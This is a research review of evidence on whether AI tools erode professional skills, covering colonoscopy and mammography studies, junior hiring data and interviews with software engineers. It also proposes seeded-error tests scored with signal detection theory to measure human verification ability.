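The two studies' results overlap, although headlines would describe one as finding deskilling and the other as finding none. For experienced doctors, the interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.53 to 0.89 in the Polish study and from 0.76 to 1.12 in the Norwegian one, so both studies are compatible with a ratio between 0.76 and 0.89. For a doctor who used to find adenomas in 28.4% of examinations, this would mean a fall to between 23% and 26%.

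The intervals overlap, but each study's best estimate lies outside the other's interval, so the overlap doesn't show that the studies agree. By a rough calculation, if AI had the same effect in both countries, the two estimates would differ this much by chance about 7% of the time. That is weak evidence of a real difference. Some difference would be unsurprising, because the studies measured different things at different times.

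Pedersen and colleagues emphasise that the Polish doctors did their unaided examinations during a period when they used AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A bad habit might fade once AI is gone, and the experienced Norwegian doctors' final-phase examinations came on average about four months after those with AI. If so, both results could be right, and a hospital would have little reason to worry about permanent damage to doctors' skills but more reason to worry about the software failing without warning.

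The choice of measure could also matter. In a colonoscopy trial that Sánchez describes, AI produced its largest gain, in percentage points, among adenomas of 5 millimetres or less. If these are also the first growths that doctors who use AI stop looking for, the Polish measure would show the loss but the Norwegian one mostly would not. Such a loss would matter less to patients than the same loss among larger growths.

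### Three years in a Japanese hospital

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023. The centre had AI in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The researchers matched patients with similar recorded characteristics, which left 4,712 examinations by 53 doctors.

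Detection without AI did not decline over the three years. Doctors who had detection rates of at least 25% before AI was introduced improved even in the rooms without it, while those with lower rates stayed about the same. The study lasted much longer than the Polish one, but the skilled doctors may have improved for reasons unrelated to AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, welcomes the result but notes that developers of the AI system were among the researchers.

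A later letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that in the same data, doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the rooms without AI, and more large adenomas. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths, which would be a serious harm. But doctors seldom overlook a large cancer, so it seems at least as likely that sicker patients ended up in the rooms without AI despite the matching. In that case, the study's reassuring result is also less reliable, because doctors in those rooms may have had more to find.

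| Study | Doctors | When they worked without AI | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, Poland | 19 experienced | Days between AI days, over about three months | Adenoma detection fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, Norway | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced | After they had stopped using AI | No clear change in detection of polyps of 5 mm or more |
| Okumura and colleagues, Japan | 53, none of them novices | In rooms without AI, over three years | Adenoma detection steady or rising |

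### Doctors who learn with AI from the start

None of these studies tests never-skilling. The Polish doctors had decades of experience before AI arrived, and Okumura and colleagues excluded examinations by novices. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* says the fall in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced doctors, but none of the doctors in that study was inexperienced. Even the Norwegian beginners had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before they got AI in the trial. They had already learned what an adenoma looks like, so their results can't show what happens to someone who learns it from an AI's marks on a screen.

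*Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice* includes five trainees, who found adenomas in 51.5% of 33 examinations with AI and 27.2% of 81 without it. The samples are small, and they measure only how much AI helped at the time. An editorial reported in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* warns that such help could act as a crutch and hide trainees' weaknesses until they have to work without it.

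Colonoscopies done without AI may also become rare. According to the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, about three quarters of 124 doctors surveyed in the US veterans' health system used AI in more than 80% of their screening and follow-up colonoscopies. A quarter worried about relying on it too much. A trainee in a unit that uses AI this often may do few colonoscopies without it, leaving her teachers little chance to see how well she works alone.

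Sánchez reports that in a large Swedish trial of breast screening, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do. Women benefit from the extra detection, but radiologists who read fewer images get less practice. The trial did not test whether the radiologists' unaided reading changed afterwards.

Other radiology trials have used AI to teach. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 12 trainees learned to assess breast ultrasound images. Those who practised with diagnostic software averaged 52 points out of 100, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. Each group had only about four people, so this is weak evidence that software could replace some of an expert's teaching. In a larger trial lasting 18 months, trainees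 who learned to diagnose thyroid nodules with AI became more accurate than those trained conventionally.

These results, like those for the teaching tools in the learning trials, may overstate what trainees learn from software that a hospital buys to handle its caseload. The tumour-cell experiment in pathology doesn't show whether using AI changed the pathologists' own skill, because it did not retest them without AI afterwards.

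### The European curriculum

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has adopted an official position on training without waiting for this evidence. *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2025) sets out the position, which the society reached through a Delphi process, a formal method of finding agreement among experts. The lead author is the Yuichi Mori mentioned earlier.

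The curriculum asks doctors to become competent in standard endoscopy and to learn the basic principles of AI. Training should also cover the biases that affect people who work with AI and the danger of relying on it too much. Units should monitor their key performance indicators for as long as they use AI.

The requirement for competence in standard endoscopy addresses never-skilling most directly, because it keeps AI from replacing early practice. It fits the evidence from calculators, which seemed to do most harm to children who had not yet learned the arithmetic. It is also cautious, given how little anyone knows about trainees. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, two Israeli gastroenterologists who wrote to the journal about the Polish study, called for regular training sessions without AI but said that professional guidelines in this area are based on little evidence.

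If a unit counts examinations done with AI together with those done without it, its overall detection rate could stay on target while its doctors' unaided rate falls, and monitoring would miss the loss of skill. van de Sande and colleagues therefore recommend tracking the two separately and regularly switching the software off for practice, either in routine work or in simulation. If AI works as well as the randomised trials suggest, about eight of every 100 real patients examined without it would leave with no adenoma found when AI would have led the doctor to one, although many of those adenomas would be small. Simulation avoids this risk, but doctors who know they are being tested may look more carefully than usual.

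## Hiring data, surveys and interviews

A curriculum can protect a trainee's early practice only if she gets a training post. A software company or an accounting firm may hire fewer juniors and give their work to AI. Economists have asked whether junior posts are disappearing and whether AI is the reason.

A job count measures the opportunity to learn, not skill. A firm may keep all its juniors but let AI do the work that would have taught them, or it may hire half as many and train each of them better. In Ide's model, who trains whom can matter more than the number of jobs. But people who are never hired can't learn on the job, so a large fall in junior hiring caused by AI would support link 1 of the claim.

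### Young workers in exposed occupations

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They followed the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at any one time. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do and divided them into five groups, from least to most exposed.

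Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed jobs therefore employed 19% fewer young people than they would have if they had kept pace with the others (89 rather than 110 for every 100 at the start). That 19% is the study's best-known figure, up from 15% in July 2025.

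Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, so a general slump in those occupations probably does not explain it. Young people in exposed jobs did not lose or leave them more often than before, so the gap came from hiring. It was largest in occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use AI to assist their own work. That distinction is based on conversations with one chatbot, Anthropic's Claude, and employers may use AI differently.

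Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap. They found much the same pattern when they excluded technology firms or computer occupations, and when they allowed for how strongly interest rates affect each occupation. Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation made more difference. Among young workers, it reduced how far the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen behind the least exposed fifth from about 18 percentage points to about nine. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of its real effect. These explanations are hard to separate because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates.

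The pandemic also complicates the comparison. Exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020 and then lost ground, so part of their decline came before ChatGPT. But by November 2022 they were roughly back to their 2018–2019 position, and they kept falling for more than three years afterward, which the end of a pandemic boom can't easily explain.

A more serious problem is that the payroll sample may not represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 percentage points in the ADP data but about two points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where it could have been due to chance. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' own summary, traces most of the discrepancy to education, health care and public administration. The national shortfall is therefore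 probably smaller than 19%, and the figure is least reliable for teachers and nurses.

### Firms that adopt AI

Exposure measures what AI could do in an occupation, whether or not anyone there uses it. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, tried to identify firms that had adopted generative AI. They searched nearly 200 million American job advertisements for what they call "GenAI integrators", people hired to build generative AI into a firm's work. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised at least one such job. By March 2025 there were 10,433 adopters, which made up 3.7% of the firms in the data but had about 16% of the jobs.

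They then used LinkedIn résumés to count junior and senior staff at each firm. From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed the same trend at adopters as at other firms. From early 2023 it fell behind at adopters, and after six quarters the gap was about 9%, according to the May 2026 version of the paper. Senior employment did not fall behind in this way. The junior gap again came mostly from slower hiring.

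The same paper has evidence about tasks, which bears more directly on link 1 than any headcount. Hosseini and Lichtinger matched a sample of advertisements to a standard list of work tasks. After 2023, the tasks that AI can do became less common in adopters' advertisements for juniors but not in those for seniors. They also looked for senior tasks moving into junior posts, as some hope will happen when AI takes over the drudgery, and found no measurable shift. Both results fit the claim, although an advertisement describes the job an employer has in mind, and juniors' actual work may differ.

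But junior employment at adopters began to fall within months of ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for work they expected AI to do soon. If those firms expected too much of AI, junior hiring could recover. However, models have improved a great deal since early 2023, so expectations that were premature then may be more realistic now.

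A comparison between firms also can't measure how many junior posts the whole economy has lost. Suppose AI adopters and other firms start with 100 juniors each. Adopters cut theirs to 95, and the other firms hire four of the people adopters would have hired. Adopters now have almost 9% fewer juniors than the other firms, but the total has fallen only from 200 to 199. What those four people learn then depends on how well the other firms train them.

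ProMarket reports a similar pattern in Sweden, where employers with a lot of AI-exposed work hired fewer people aged 22 to 25. Departures changed only about a quarter as much as hires. Swedish law generally makes employers dismiss the newest staff first. Because this limits their choice of whom to let go, they may find it easier to leave vacancies unfilled than to dismiss people.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

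Most occupations in which AI can do much of the work are also ones that people can do from home. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that researchers have blamed AI for the effects of remote work. The rank correlation between occupations' exposure to AI and their exposure to remote work is 0.77, where 1 would mean that both measures put occupations in exactly the same order. Software developers are near the top of both rankings, and electricians are near the bottom.

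They have a plausible reason why remote work would hurt juniors in particular. A junior takes up a senior colleague's time, and supervising her from a distance takes more of it. She also learns more slowly if she can't watch people or ask quick questions, so a firm waits longer for a return on hiring her.

Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they considered exposure to AI and exposure to remote work separately, each predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires, comparing occupations two standard deviations apart in exposure. When they included both in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. In a further test, firms and regions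 that had advertised more remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors than others with a similar mix of occupations.

David Deming, a Harvard economist, also favours remote work as the explanation. He told OPB (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026) that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT's release. Peter Cappelli of the Wharton School is less convinced by the paper. He told Fortune (2026) that it measures remote work very indirectly and AI use even less directly. He doesn't blame AI either, because employers tell him they mainly use it as an excuse for cuts they wanted to make anyway.

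Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the test on their payroll data, using Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work. The gap for the youngest workers shrank only from about 18 to 15 percentage points. Young workers also lost ground in exposed jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. The two teams used different data, and one defined juniors by age while the other used position and work history. Nobody has yet shown which of these differences explains the disagreement.

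Hosseini and Lichtinger's design is less open to the objection, because it compares firms that adopted AI with firms that did not. Their strictest test removes anything that affects a firm's juniors and seniors equally, but remote work is supposed to affect juniors more. If firms with many remote staff were also quicker to adopt AI, as research that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggests, some of the 9% could still be due to remote work. The two causes may also work together. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that the pandemic split junior office work into separate digital tasks, which are easier to automate.

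If remote work is the main cause, firms could restore junior posts by bringing juniors and their supervisors into the office together, but this would not work if AI is the main cause. People who started work after 2022 may also have had both less supervision and more AI, so if researchers later find them weak at checking, they will have trouble telling which was responsible.

### Graduates and longer trends

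Figures on recent graduates don't settle the question. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) puts their unemployment rate in the United States at 5.6% in the second quarter of 2026, and their underemployment rate, the share working in jobs that don't usually need a degree, at 42%. According to OPB, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis found that companies were less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that can be done remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in young workers' unemployment.

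*Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, concludes that AI is probably not driving the weak job market, because unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. This is a reasonable argument about young people in general, but AI could still cut junior hiring at law firms or software companies without much effect on the national unemployment rate.

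Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, looked at the kind of work people do instead of their age. He had a language model score 19,265 task descriptions by whether they involve producing something or judging it, and compared a sample of the scores with those of four people. White-collar occupations that mostly involve producing things have grown more slowly than the others in every period since 2012, and the trend did not change after 2022, so employers were already moving away from such work long before generative AI. Gan also tested whether young people in production-heavy occupations had become less likely to be employed, and found no effect. That test would miss people who never entered the occupation, which is where the other researchers found the change.

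AI has probably reduced junior hiring at some firms, and the evidence is strongest for firms that have visibly adopted it. Nobody has established how large the effect is across the economy. In most of these data, the youngest workers include customer service staff and others whose training takes weeks, so the figures don't measure how many fewer people are starting out as lawyers or engineers.

### How long a shortage of experts would take to appear

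Even a large cut in junior hiring would take years to reduce the number of experts. Suppose a profession takes in 2,500 people a year. Each works for 40 years, the first ten as a trainee, so the profession has 25,000 trainees and 75,000 experts. It then cuts its intake by 20%, to 2,000.

For ten years, the number of experts doesn't change, because everyone who becomes an expert in that time started before the cut. After that, 2,000 people become experts each year and 2,500 retire, so the number falls by 500 a year. It reaches 70,000 20 years after the cut and settles at 60,000 after 40.

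The profession might restore its old intake once it notices a shortage. If it does so in year 20, after losing 5,000 experts, the number of experts keeps falling for another ten years because the last small cohorts are still in training. The number then stays at 65,000 until year 40, when the small cohorts begin to retire, and doesn't fully recover until year 60.

| Years after the cut | Experts if the cut is permanent | Experts if the old intake returns in year 20 |
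|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| 10 | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| 20 | 70,000 | 70,000 |
| 30 | 65,000 | 65,000 |
| 40 | 60,000 | 65,000 |
| 50 | 60,000 | 70,000 |
| 60 | 60,000 | 75,000 |

The example assumes that every earlier cohort was the same size, that everyone qualifies after exactly ten years and nobody leaves early, and that no experts arrive from elsewhere. Real professions can recruit abroad or persuade experts to retire later. If every expert retired two years later, that would add about 5,000. Professions could also take in more than 2,500 people a year after noticing the shortage, though the extra recruits would still need ten years of training. The 20% cut is invented, and the 19% gap in the payroll data is not an estimate of it.

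Gan derives a similar delay from equations. He assumes that a fixed share of experts leaves each year, instead of everyone leaving at the same age. At his illustrative rate of 3.3% a year, half of the eventual loss arrives about 21 years after the first small cohort becomes senior, compared with 15 years in the example above. His data ended in 2025, so he could not test the prediction.

The profession may need fewer experts by then, if AI lets each of them do more or if machines do the checking. But AI can also increase the amount of work to check by making drafts easier to produce, and that would happen immediately. Gan gives an example in which machines can check 20% of the work and experts can check half of the rest, so 60% gets checked. If the number of drafts doubles and the number of experts doesn't, only 40% gets checked. He looked for signs of this at ICLR, a large AI research conference.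 The number of reviews has kept pace with submissions, at about four per paper since 2021, but reviews are shorter than in 2022 and reviewers are less confident in them. An increase in inexperienced reviewers would have the same effect, so this evidence is only suggestive.

These calculations count experts but don't measure their skill. Suppose the profession never cuts its intake, but experts who trained with AI catch 60 out of 100 seeded errors, while their predecessors catch 80. After 20 years, a third of the experts have trained with AI and the average is about 73. After 40 years it is 60. The profession still has 75,000 experts throughout, so the loss wouldn't appear in its employment figures. As Gan points out, any profession that hires fewer people will eventually have fewer experts. Each expert's judgment would get worse only if judgment depends on practice, and employment data can't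 test whether it does.

### What practitioners report

Surveys and interviews can show what payroll records don't, such as who does which task and how closely anyone supervises it. According to Scientific American, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians in a survey of American health-care workers published in June 2026 worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

Such worry is evidence about morale, and perhaps about how much people use AI, but it is a poor measure of lost skill. The accountants who had forgotten how to handle fixed assets were complacent until their firm withdrew the software, while a physician who worries may practise more as a result. The least worried people could therefore have lost the most skill.

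*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025) is a survey about effort. It covered 319 people who used generative AI in office and professional work, and collected 936 examples of how they had used it. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more.

The second result fits the idea that fundamentals help people question AI output. But people may also trust AI more on easy tasks, which need less thought anyway. The survey recorded how hard people believed they had thought, but did not test whether they had caught the AI's mistakes or could have done the work alone.

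Boston Consulting Group (BCG) asked 70 senior executives in several industries about the loss of human skills. Half said they were already observing it in their organisations, and 53% cited slower development of junior staff. This is evidence of what executives believe, but they mostly see finished work, which can hide a loss of skill, and BCG sells advice on such problems. Only one in ten of the companies had an organisation-wide strategy or specific projects to address the problem.

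### Interviews with engineers and students in South Korea

*Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (Yu and Moon, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how tasks have changed. In March 2026, the two Seoul National University researchers interviewed six software engineers with at least six years' experience and eight students or recent graduates, for about 50 minutes each. They chose South Korea partly because workers there use AI unusually often and large technology companies have mostly stopped their open recruitment of junior engineers.

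The senior engineers generally said they now gave AI the simple coding, first attempts at debugging and documentation that they would once have given to a junior. A startup founder had let many of his junior engineers go in the second half of 2025 and reported "no impact whatsoever". He could not think of anything a junior did better than a Claude subscription costing 100,000 won, roughly $70. An engineer at a large company disagreed, saying that juniors there did much the same work and learned much the same things as before, with AI as an addition. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training programmes may keep AI from absorbing juniors' work, but they have only one such case.

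The students described a related loss at university. One said he had seen only good examples and so didn't know what to avoid. Another had presented AI-written material during an internship without understanding or checking it, because there was no time. A third compared a course with assignments that AI could do to one without such assignments. He got the same grade in both, but felt he had learned much more in the course without them and that the other had mainly made him better at using GPT.

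The student had not wanted to use AI for his assignments, but he started because everyone else was using it and getting nearly perfect marks. This matters because many proposed remedies rely on learners choosing to struggle. When a university grades students against one another, a student who chooses to struggle may get a lower mark, and a junior employee competing for promotion could face the same choice.

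Students and seniors described the missing knowledge in similar terms. A senior engineer at a resale company said a senior is someone who knows how work should not be done, and that juniors can no longer learn this from bad examples. If she is right, novices lack something close to the ability to check work, and the developers who learned Trio by fixing their own errors are an example of how people acquire it. Help Net Security's *AI took more than junior developer jobs and the bill comes later* describes how her team trains newcomers. Their first task can be as small as adding a missing full stop to a real project and taking the change through review. Later tasks come with less guidance, until the newcomer has to find a problem and solve it alone.

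Yu and Moon interviewed students who had not yet started their careers and established engineers, but no one currently working as a junior. The seniors could report which tasks they no longer delegated, but could only guess what juniors were failing to learn. The study had only fourteen participants, found through the researchers' own contacts, so it can show how the loss might happen but not how often it does.

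Engineers know whether they still give bug fixes to juniors, and students know whether they wrote their own assignments, but neither group can report reliably on skills the students never acquired. One student said, "I don't know what I don't know." Yu and Moon also cite a study of novice programmers in which those who struggled with AI tools often believed they had done better than they had. Students who think they learned little could also be mistaken, since they may be judging by how hard the course felt.

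The founder's report has a different weakness, because he made his observation within about nine months of letting the juniors go. In the example of the profession that cuts its intake, nobody would notice a shortage of experts that soon either, and he still has engineers who trained before AI to check its work. He told Yu and Moon that his generation could judge AI output because of its experience, which the next generation would not have. He called this a serious problem that nobody had solved.

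## Measurements that would test the claim

To test the startup founder's claim about the next generation of engineers, a researcher would have to give both generations the same AI output to check, and know in advance which parts are wrong.

### The central test

The participants would all be at the same career stage, say five years in, but some would have trained before generative AI and some with it. Each would approve or reject the same 200 pieces of AI-written work, such as changes to a program. The researcher would have seeded errors in 40 of them, and independent experts would have confirmed that the other 160 were sound.

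Each participant judges half of the outputs alone and half with comments from an AI reviewer, some of which are wrong. The researcher varies which half comes with comments, in case one half is easier. Gan and Gan (2026) explain in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* why testing people with AI isn't enough. In their simulated example, an organisation with an excellent automated checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works and 21.5% when it first fails. They chose the numbers for illustration, but a firm that tested its staff only with the checker running would see just the first figure.

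Afterwards, everyone solves some similar problems without AI, which helps to show whether people who missed an error lacked the knowledge to see it. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) separates checking from producing in another way. Its participants work with AI on a program that predicts which employees will leave a company, and they also correct the same flawed plan and flawed output without AI. Corrections are harder to mark than approvals, but they show whether someone rejected the work for the right reason.

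Perhaps ten of the 40 errors should be faults that reviewers rarely see, such as a retried payment that charges a customer twice. Reviewers trained with AI might catch common errors as well as earlier reviewers did but still miss these. The researcher should report results for rare and common errors separately, because a single average could hide a large drop in how many rare ones reviewers catch.

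### Age, calendar year and cohort

This test is difficult to run in October 2026 because someone with five years' experience started work in 2021 and has probably had access to generative AI for most of her career. People who reached five years' experience before ChatGPT was released now have nearly nine years or more. Researchers can either find scores recorded when the earlier group was at that point or compare people at different career stages.

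The second option runs into a difficulty that, according to *Age-Period-Cohort Analysis*, has held up this kind of research for nearly a century. Suppose each extra year of experience changes a person's score by a points, each later calendar year changes everyone's score by p points, and each later year of entry changes it by c points. A researcher can make three comparisons:

- People with one more year of experience, in the same survey, differ by a − c.
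- The same people a year later differ by a + p.
- People at the same career stage a year later differ by p + c.

The year someone entered the profession is the calendar year minus their years of experience, so there are only two independent facts for estimating three effects. Suppose scores in a single survey rise by one point per year of experience, and the same people score one point higher the following year. Experience may add a point a year while nothing else changes. Or experience may add nothing, while each cohort is a point worse than the one before and the test gets a point easier every year. Both explanations fit the scores perfectly, but the founder would be right only under the second. *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023) gives the general rule that adding the same number to the yearly effects of age and cohort, and subtracting it from the yearly effect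 of the calendar year, leaves the fit unchanged.

Only steady trends are impossible to separate in this way. A sudden drop that begins with people who started work in 2023 would stand out against a smooth trend. But AI spread through workplaces over several years, and some of the same people had disrupted schooling or learned their jobs from home, so even a sudden drop would have more than one possible cause.

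Researchers can narrow the range by making explicit assumptions, as *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects* does. Suppose that people at the same career stage score one point lower each year, so p + c = −1. If everything that changes scores from one calendar year to the next adds up to at most 0.2 points a year in either direction, then c must be between −1.2 and −0.8, so each cohort is worse than the one before. *Digital exclusion among middle-aged and older adults in China* (2026) applied this method to three national surveys and calculated the largest and smallest slopes its assumptions allowed.

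Reusing the same cases helps justify the assumption about p, because the test can't get easier. However, AI may also erode the skills of people who trained before it arrived, which would affect p too. Researchers therefore need to keep testing those people as well.

### Hospitals and firms that adopt AI at different times

A better way around the problem is to compare people who started in the same year at places with different tools. Suppose one hospital gives its trainees a diagnostic program in 2027 and another waits until 2030. Before 2027, trainees finishing their third year caught 74% of seeded errors at the first hospital and 73% at the second. In 2030, the new group finishing their third year catches 66% and 71%. The detection rate has fallen by eight percentage points at the first hospital and two at the second, so the estimated effect of the program is a loss of six points. Weaker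 schooling or harder cases would affect both hospitals and so cancel out.

This works only if the two hospitals would have changed in the same way without the tool. A hospital that adopts early may also be short of teachers, in which case its trainees would have fallen behind anyway. Gan and Gan propose choosing the order of adoption at random, which is called a stepped-wedge design. Every team eventually gets the tool, so managers may be more willing to take part than if half the teams had to go without.

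Testing effects on training would take a long time, because the last hospitals to get the program would have to go without it until a group of trainees had finished there. By then the program may be out of date, and patients at those hospitals would have missed whatever benefit it brings. Trainees also move between hospitals and have chatbots on their phones. Both would make the groups with and without the program more alike, so finding no difference would be weaker evidence than finding a large one.

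Veterans at the same hospitals should also take the test. If they lose six points too, the trainees' loss may be much the same as deskilling, which refresher courses might reverse. If only the trainees fall behind, never-skilling is the better explanation. Gan and Gan also suggest randomly assigning some people extra training to see whether it can replace the practice they lost.

### Scoring the test

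Suppose cohort A trained before AI and cohort B trained with it, and a typical member of each gets these results without AI:

| | Cohort A | Cohort B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs caught | 30 of 40 (75%) | 22 of 40 (55%) |
| Sound outputs rejected | 16 of 160 (10%) | 10 of 160 (6.25%) |
| All outputs judged correctly | 174 of 200 (87%) | 172 of 200 (86%) |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.96 | 1.66 |
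| Criterion | 0.30 | 0.70 |

B misses more errors but rejects sound work less often, so overall accuracy is nearly the same. Measuring accuracy alone would therefore hide the difference in errors caught.

Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed for tasks such as reading a radar screen, separates two reasons for missing an error. A checker may be poor at telling faulty work from sound work, or she may demand a lot of evidence before she objects. The first is her discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), and the second is her criterion:

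d′ = z(share of faulty work caught) − z(share of sound work rejected)

criterion = −½ × [z(share of faulty work caught) + z(share of sound work rejected)]

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A share of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1 and 16% gives about −1. For cohort A, z is 0.67 for the faulty work and −1.28 for the sound work, so d′ is about 1.96 and the criterion is about 0.30. Someone who approved and rejected work at random would have a d′ of zero. A higher criterion means more reluctance to reject.

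B is somewhat worse at telling good work from bad and much more reluctant to reject. If B kept its own d′ but adopted A's criterion, it would catch about 28 errors instead of 22, closing three quarters of the gap. It would also reject about 21 sound outputs, compared with A's 16, because it discriminates less well. If B were limited to 16 false rejections, it would catch about 26 errors. Reluctance therefore accounts for between half and three quarters of the gap, depending on whether B is matched to A on false rejections or on criterion.

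Reluctance to flag faults and inability to see them have different remedies. A firm can reduce the reluctance by letting juniors pass doubtful cases to a colleague without embarrassment, or by telling them how many errors they are missing. That would do little for people who can't see the faults, who need to learn what faulty work looks like. Learning this probably takes practice and certainly takes longer.

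The same scores can show whether people make good use of AI. Under the model Gan and Gan use, if a person and an AI reviewer draw on independent evidence, the square of their combined d′ is the sum of the squares of their individual d′ scores. A person with a d′ of 1.5 and an AI with a d′ of 2 should together reach 2.5, since 1.5² + 2² = 2.5². If they only reach 2, the person is adding nothing, either because they defer to the AI or because both pick up the same evidence. The sum holds only if the AI gives a graded suspicion score, because a plain "pass" or "fail" discards information that the person can't recover.

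### How many people to test

If the table showed one person from each cohort, the difference of 0.30 in d′ could easily be due to chance, because its standard error, a measure of how far off an estimate is likely to be, would be about 0.36. Precision depends as much on the number of sound cases as on the number of faulty ones. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 sound and 100 faulty cases measures one person's d′ with a standard error of about 0.25, and that raising the number of sound cases to 400 lowers it to 0.16.

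To compare cohorts, suppose that people trained before AI really catch 75% of errors and people trained with it catch 65%. A researcher usually wants at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists (its "power") and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The standard formula then gives the number of judgments of faulty outputs that each cohort has to make:

[1.96 × √(2 × 0.70 × 0.30) + 0.84 × √(0.75 × 0.25 + 0.65 × 0.35)]² ÷ 0.10² ≈ 328

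The 0.70 is the average of the two rates, and the 0.10 is the difference between them.

One person's judgments tend to resemble one another, so a study in which each person judges 40 faulty outputs needs more judgments than one in which every judgment comes from a different person. A careful engineer, for example, does well on most of her 40, so her fortieth adds less information than a new person's first. The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance. If it is 0.1, the researcher has to multiply the number of judgments by 1 + (40 − 1) × 0.1, or 4.9. The 328 judgments needed per cohort if all were independent then become about 1,607, which takes 41 people rather than nine.

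If each person checks only 20 faulty outputs, the multiplier drops to 2.9 and 48 people per cohort are enough. Adding seven people per cohort therefore halves each person's work, leaving time for the half of the test that they do with AI. About 50 people per cohort would also be enough to detect the difference of 0.3 in d′, if true d′ varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.4 (an invented figure).

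A smaller loss is much harder to detect. Telling 75% from 70% would take about 180 people per cohort, even if each person checked 20 faulty outputs. People who trained at the same hospital had the same teachers, so 48 people from two hospitals would provide much less information than 48 from twenty. The results of a test with only 20 or 40 seeded errors may also depend on which errors the researcher chose, so it would be safer to give people different selections from a larger bank.

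### Test sets for mammography readers

British breast screening has come closest to running the central test, for reasons unrelated to AI. Everyone who reads mammograms for the national programme must take part in PERFORMS (Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening). Readers judge the same sets of 60 difficult cases, chosen by experienced radiologists, and immediately see how their decisions compare with those of an expert panel.

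Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025), in *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, collected the results of 1,258 readers on ten sets from 2012 to 2023. The average reader recalled 87.5% of the breasts with cancer and correctly cleared 79.2% of the others, a d′ of about 1.96. AI was only beginning to enter routine screening by 2023, so these results could be the baseline that most professions lack.

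In 2023, a program made by Lunit read the same 600 cases. It recalled 88.7% of the breasts with cancer and cleared 87.4% of the others, for a d′ of about 2.36. Taib and colleagues report that Lunit funded the research but had no part in producing it. The result is evidence against link 4 for this one task, though it doesn't show whether the program missed the same cancers as the readers. If it missed different ones, a human reader could still catch some of them.

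The scheme has also compared newcomers with established readers. An abstract in *British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting 2016* (2016) reports that 59 new readers correctly recalled 72.9% of cases that needed it, compared with 85.9% for 726 more experienced readers. It gives 85.9% and 83.6% for healthy cases correctly cleared. On these figures, d′ was about 1.7 for the newcomers and 2.1 for the others, and the newcomers were more reluctant to recall. (The abstract calls the newcomers' 85.9% "significantly lower", so either the wording or the figures must be wrong. Swapping the figures leaves both conclusions intact.)

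These newcomers started long before generative AI and still resembled cohort B. A researcher who compared today's newcomers with today's veterans would therefore find a similar gap even if AI had done no harm. To detect harm from AI, she has to compare today's newcomers with those of 2016.

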